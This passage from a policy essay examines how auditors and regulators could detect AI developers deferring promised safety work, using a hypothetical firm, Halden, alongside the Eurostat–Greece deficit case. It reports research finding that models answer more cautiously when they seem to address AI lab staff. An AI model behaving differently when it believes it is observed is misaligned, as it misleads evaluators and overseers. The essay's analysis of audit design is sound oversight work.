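| No required work deferred | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The signal flags 70% of the releases with deferred work and 15% of the others. Just under half of the releases it flags (14 of 29) involve deferred work. The 70% figure is based on only 20 deferrals, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 50% to 90%.

Flagging a release when any of the seven signals fires makes false alarms more common. If each signal had a 15% false-alarm rate and they were independent, at least one would fire for 68% of releases with no deferred work. Requiring two signals would reduce this to 28%, but would also miss more real deferrals. The signals probably aren't independent, so researchers would have to measure the combined rate directly.

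Releases from the same company resemble one another, so a signal could seem accurate because it reflects one developer's habits, such as publishing reports late. To check for this, researchers could set the signal's cutoffs using eleven companies and test it on the twelfth, then repeat the process, leaving out each company in turn.

Earnings research suggests also testing whether a signal weakens when the incentive behind it does. According to Burgstahler and Chuk, an earlier study found that the cluster of small profits disappeared after the United States tightened its accounting laws in 2002, although the statistical quirks that critics blamed for it remained. Lahr also found a large drop after 2003 in companies' avoidance of losses, but not in their avoidance of falling profits.

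Researchers could also test whether SB 53 discourages deferral by comparing models above and below the law's computing threshold. If it does, the share of safety work done late should have fallen after 1 January 2026, and by more for models above the threshold. If the share fell equally in both groups, the law probably wasn't the reason. Researchers would need developers' own computing figures to sort the models.

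## Who could audit, and how the signals could fail

Researchers would need developers' dated internal records to test the signals properly, but almost nobody outside the companies can see them. People who check AI companies' promises today rely mostly on what the companies publish.

### What outsiders can establish now

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the US government, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights from theft. It split the promises into 30 yes-or-no criteria and gave a company a point for each one that the company's own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, with an average of 53%.

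Apple's score looks worse than it is, because the company had signed only five months before the cutoff, while all the others had signed at least 15 months before it. The search for evidence also went back to the start of 2023, before any company had signed, so companies could get credit for things they were already doing.

The lowest scores were for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have done the work. The companies had promised to protect their weights but not to publish how, and a detailed description could help a thief. Some of the 16 also develop few models of their own.

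The study has a more basic limit for anyone looking for deferral, because the scores don't depend on when the work happened. A company that finished its tests a year after release got the same point as one that finished them beforehand. Wang and colleagues suggest that six months after making a promise, companies publish a report on what they did about it. That would give outsiders at least one dated document to compare with the promise.

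The Future of Life Institute got somewhat further by asking companies questions. For its Summer 2026 index, it collected public evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sent them a survey that included three questions about internal use. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The five companies that answered the survey have the five highest grades. Safer companies may be more open, but openness also raises grades directly, because answering the survey is one of the index's 37 indicators and reviewers have less to give credit for when a company stays silent. The grades therefore reflect both safety and openness, and outsiders can't separate the two.

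The index adds detail on the four leading developers' retreat from their promises to pause. Some made the promise depend on what competitors do. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. The proposals didn't define what would trigger a pause or who would decide. Hardly any record could show an auditor that a company had broken such a promise.

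The reviewers had less evidence on internal use. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of broad internal use beforehand "rather than after". It credited Google with extending its framework to internal use, but couldn't tell which body at Google could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. OpenAI has since announced a review before staff use a model. Someone with access to the company would have to check whether the reviews happen on time.

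### Auditors before standards

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to outside assessment when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company sets up internal controls, an internal team checks that they work, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them independently, and a committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed. The controls apply during training as well as deployment, so they should cover models that a company never releases.

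The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December. The companies then agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have "minimum internal standards" for their controls by 31 January 2027, as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports. They must also announce a plan for the controls by the end of December.

The auditors are due a month before the standards. That could be useful, because early auditors can point out which draft standards are too vague to check. But an auditor who helps write the standards will later be judging its own work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns about this kind of conflict and notes that the Accord doesn't define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would benefit from strict qualifications for auditors, though that doesn't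 make the warning wrong.

The auditors also have no deadline for finishing, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Halden could sign a contract on 30 December, receive no findings for two years and still have met every deadline. The companies "will aim" to hold the board committees' first review by 31 January, which is not a firm commitment.

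Even the auditor's job is unclear. Under the Accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls work, but in December the White House spoke of hiring one "to monitor model safety". Neither description mentions comparing promised work with finished work, which most of the audit signals require. Someone who watches models for dangerous behavior might never look at the list of safeguards a company had promised. None of the four layers includes a public report.

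How much the auditors can see will probably matter more than when they start. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more private information and look at the company as a whole, including its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. Auditors would probably need this second level to measure the reconciliation residual and the late-work share. They could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and according to the paper, the top two levels are not yet feasible. An auditor who found a residual of zero in 2027 would therefore have to acknowledge that Halden might be keeping a second list.

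There is no agreed standard for a rigorous audit either, Krywko reported in September in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with about the same access as the companies' own risk teams and a right to publish. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, replied that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. But he also thought that auditors who worked and socialized with a company's staff would become friends with them and find it hard to criticize them.

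Halden's language filter shows why interviews matter. A document might record the filter as complete, while the engineer who built it could quickly tell an auditor that nobody had tried it in French.

### What public authorities can demand

The European Commission has stronger powers than any auditor a company hires. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, August 2026). Under the AI Act, it can also demand documents, appoint outside experts to run the evaluation and request access to a model's source code. Its main weakness is that it is unsettled whether the Act covers models a company hasn't put on the market.

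California's attorney general enforces SB 53 and can sue a large developer for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, breaking its own framework or making a materially false statement. The law doesn't require an outside audit. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on how serious it is. If Halden's revenue were $2 billion a year, $1 million would be about four hours of revenue. The European maximum would be $60 million, or 11 days of revenue.

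The good-faith exception to the ban on false statements could depend on a developer's own records. Suppose Halden's framework requires the language filter before release, and Halden states in its system card of 3 March that it followed the framework. The exception probably protects the managers if they believed the filter was working because a test had wrongly shown that it was, but probably not if a debt card from 1 March lists the filter as unfinished.

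### What Eurostat learned from Greece

Eurostat does a similar job for national deficits. Governments can't decide what counts as a deficit, because an EU regulation sets the accounting rules and Eurostat publishes a manual on applying them to awkward cases. Governments send their figures to Eurostat twice a year. Eurostat checks them, asks questions and publishes the results about three weeks later. If the answers don't satisfy it, Eurostat can attach a public reservation to a country's figures or amend them itself. Later revisions are normal, and a country's deficit for a given year can change several times.

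Eurostat had far weaker powers when it needed them most. By 2004, it knew that Greece had been understating its deficits for years, and it publicly questioned Greek figures several times after that. Yet in spring 2009 Greece reported a projected deficit of 3.7% of GDP for the year. In October, after an election, a new government put the deficit at 12.5%, and a year later Eurostat put it at 15.4%.

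The misreporting lasted partly because Eurostat depended on a Greek statistical office that belonged to the finance ministry, which wanted the deficit to be small. Eurostat's staff could visit to discuss methods but couldn't audit the accounts behind the figures. After the first scandal, the Commission asked for stronger powers, but the member governments refused in 2005. The European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010) blamed deliberate misreporting and institutions that left the statistics open to political pressure.

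Governments changed their minds in 2010, and inspectors can now examine the accounts of ministries, regions and other public bodies when they suspect serious problems. Since 2011, the EU has also been able to fine a euro country up to 0.2% of its GDP for misreporting deliberately or through serious negligence. In 2015 it fined Spain about €19 million because the region of Valencia had left health spending out of its accounts.

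| | Eurostat | European Commission, on AI | California's attorney general | Auditor under the Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | The EU | The EU, but companies define acceptable risk | Mostly the company | The companies |
| Access to private records | Public bodies' accounts | Documents and models | By subpoena | Not specified |
| Power to correct a published claim | Yes | Can order changes to a model, but not rewrite a system card | Has to go to court | Not specified |
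| Maximum fine | 0.2% of GDP | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | None |

An AI auditor would need three of Eurostat's powers in some form. Developers would have to use the same definition of an open safety obligation, or the auditor's count could not be compared with theirs. The auditor would need records from people other than those whose work is late, such as the engineers who switch safeguards on and off. It should also be free to publish a reservation.

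The power to publish a reservation may be the easiest to copy. Halden's auditor could state in one sentence that it could not confirm that three required safeguards were working on 3 March, without going to court or revealing dangerous details. But this may have limited effect, since Eurostat's reservations about Greece were public for years and the misreporting continued.

### If developers manage the signals

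A developer that knows how an auditor looks for deferral can arrange its records to pass. Halden could close debt cards on weak evidence, or split one late project into ten tasks, nine of which are finished. It could also stop setting deadlines for its promises, so that none is ever overdue. The history of deficit limits suggests that some developers would do this.

How hard developers try to game a signal should depend on what is at stake. Governments hid borrowing from the deficit because the EU limited the deficit. Nobody faced a fine for a large stock-flow adjustment, which may be why the adjustment stayed informative. An audit signal will probably stay useful longer if auditors use it only to decide where to look. If a regulator fined Halden whenever its late-work share passed 20%, Halden would soon keep the share just below that limit.

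Random checks also make false records risky. Suppose Halden reports 60 obligations as closed, but 6 of them are still open. An auditor who picks 10 at random and examines each properly has a 68% chance of finding at least one false entry. With 20, the chance is 92%. Halden can't prepare by tidying up a few entries, because it doesn't know which ones the auditor will choose. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria and protect them from gaming. They also want standard contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

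Test results can mislead an auditor even when nobody is managing them. According to Krywko, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, reported in August 2026 that models behave differently depending on who they appear to be talking to. The effects were small on average, but answers to people presented as AI lab employees tended to be more cautious. An auditor who tests Halden's model openly might therefore see better behavior than a hospital technician does. This problem doesn't affect signals based on dates and work records, but it can affect tests of whether a safeguard works, so an auditor should run some of those tests through an ordinary customer's account.

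None of this helps much against a developer that promises less. Halden could pass every check with a framework that contained four easy promises.

### If honest records become evidence

Halden's lawyers may prefer that nobody write the debt cards. A card that lists the missing filter proves that Halden knew about the gap, and the other side in a lawsuit would ask for the card. Engineers who expect this will describe gaps vaguely or mention them only in conversation. The auditor and Halden then both lose their best source of information.

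Fines can give Halden a reason not to record the gap. Suppose the fine for releasing the model without the filter is $1 million, and there is a 30% chance that the authorities find out if Halden keeps no record. The expected fine is $300,000. If Halden records the gap and the authorities always see the record, the fine is a certain $1 million. Recording the gap therefore raises Halden's expected fine by $700,000.

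A regulator could fix this by fining a developer less than $300,000 for a gap it recorded itself, or more than about $3.3 million for one it concealed. The larger fine exceeds SB 53's maximum for a single violation. The smaller fine is also risky, because a company that earns $5 million a week from a model would gladly pay $250,000 to release it without a filter. The smaller fine should therefore apply only if Halden limits the danger in the meantime and finishes the work by the original date.

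Brundage and colleagues propose legal protections, called safe harbors, for good-faith safety research and auditing, but say these should leave no gap in liability. Protecting a developer's own record of shortcomings in its safety work would go further than their proposal, and injured people should still be able to sue for the harm itself.

Individuals need protection as well. Andreas Georgiou took over the Greek statistical office in 2010 and sent Eurostat the corrected deficit figure for 2009. Eurostat accepted it, but Greek prosecutors pursued him for years, and in 2017 a court gave him a two-year suspended sentence for submitting the figure without his board's approval. An engineer at Halden who reopened a closed debt card would risk far less than Georgiou did, but could easily lose a promotion.

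The objection is strongest while there is no legal protection, and a voluntary register would probably be incomplete until there was. But a developer needs some record of its unfinished work to finish it. Although a list might embarrass Halden, without one it would have to rely on memory.

### If disclosure helps attackers

Publishing Halden's whole register would be reckless, because most entries that an auditor would want to read would also help people who want to do harm. For example, someone who wants to make a weapon could read "The filter works only in English" and make their requests in French.

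The public doesn't need the whole register, though. Halden could publish that it has three open obligations in biology, that all three were due on 3 March and that one has no temporary limit, without mentioning languages. It could add the details once the filter worked. Software companies already handle security flaws in much the same way. People who find a flaw commonly give the maker about 90 days to fix it before they publish it.

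Secrecy also protects less than it seems to when a gap is easy to find. If the filter misses questions in French, attackers discover the gap within an hour, while the hospital-software firm, which never thought to try French, goes on assuming that the filter works. A gap that takes experts weeks to find deserves more secrecy.

The harder problem is who decides what to redact. Under Amodei's proposal, Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding for being unfavorable. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would still be "a political and commercial question". Legal privilege looks like the easiest of the three grounds to abuse. If Halden's lawyers commissioned the register of gaps, Halden might claim that all of it was privileged. It would be safer to let the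 auditor or a regulator rule on redactions, and to keep every redacted gap in the published count.

### If the rule itself is weak

Before the 1997 transfer, France asked Eurostat whether it could count France Telecom's pension payment as revenue, and Eurostat said yes. Even the best auditor would have confirmed that France had followed the rules. An auditor of GPT-5.3-Codex could likewise have accepted OpenAI's reading of its own framework and reported full compliance. This seems the most damaging of the four objections, because an auditor's approval would make a weak rule look stronger than it is.

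An auditor can respond by assessing separately whether Halden did what its framework requires and what a reasonable framework would have required that Halden's doesn't. Brundage and colleagues include both, since they want auditors to compare a company's practices with regulations and industry best practice as well as with its own policies. The audit report on Halden might then read "complied with all four of its promises; 11 common safeguards not promised".

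The Accord's signatories could write the list of common safeguards, since they have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, but they share an interest in keeping it short. The EU Code is a better starting point because independent experts led the drafting, although it leaves each company to define acceptable risk. The list could also become outdated within months, so an auditor could treat it as advisory and report missing safeguards without counting every one as a failure.

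Even a good list can only expose a weak rule, not change it. Eurostat's advisers argued openly about the pension rule, and it still survived the committee's vote in 2003.

### Telling a regulator and telling everyone

Developers will tell a regulator more than they tell the public. A confidential report can identify the language in which a filter fails and the customers who haven't added their own screening, and it can give the engineers' honest estimate of when they will finish. It is also less likely to go through several rounds of editing by people worried about press coverage.

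But outsiders can't tell what a regulator does with a confidential report. California's internal-use summaries could be late or poor, or go unread, and the public wouldn't know. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force told companies in October to report incidents. A regulator may also have reasons to be lenient. It may want to keep a large employer in the state, or its small staff may depend on the company's cooperation.

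Public reporting allows scrutiny by people whom no company chose. The Midas Project found the disputed clause in OpenAI's framework by reading published documents, and consumer groups tested the talking toys without anyone's permission. Publicity also makes hiding deferral more damaging to a company's reputation. But companies write public documents defensively. Milesi-Ferretti's warning about too much transparency also applies if the underlying rule is so rigid that a developer can't admit to a harmless two-day delay.

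The two can cover different parts of the same record.

| Information about each gap | Auditor and regulator | Public |
|---|---|---|
| That it exists, and its general subject | At once | At once |
| Original due date and any new date | At once | At once |
| Whether a temporary limit is in place | At once | At once |
| How to get past the safeguard | At once, under strict security | After the fix, if it is safe by then |
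| Test data and customers' names | On request | No |

With this division, a journalist could see that Halden had 14 open obligations in January and 31 in July, and ask the regulator what it was doing about them. Halden could still misstate the count, so the auditor would have to check the public figures against the confidential record. California could start smaller, by publishing the date each developer's internal-use summary arrived.
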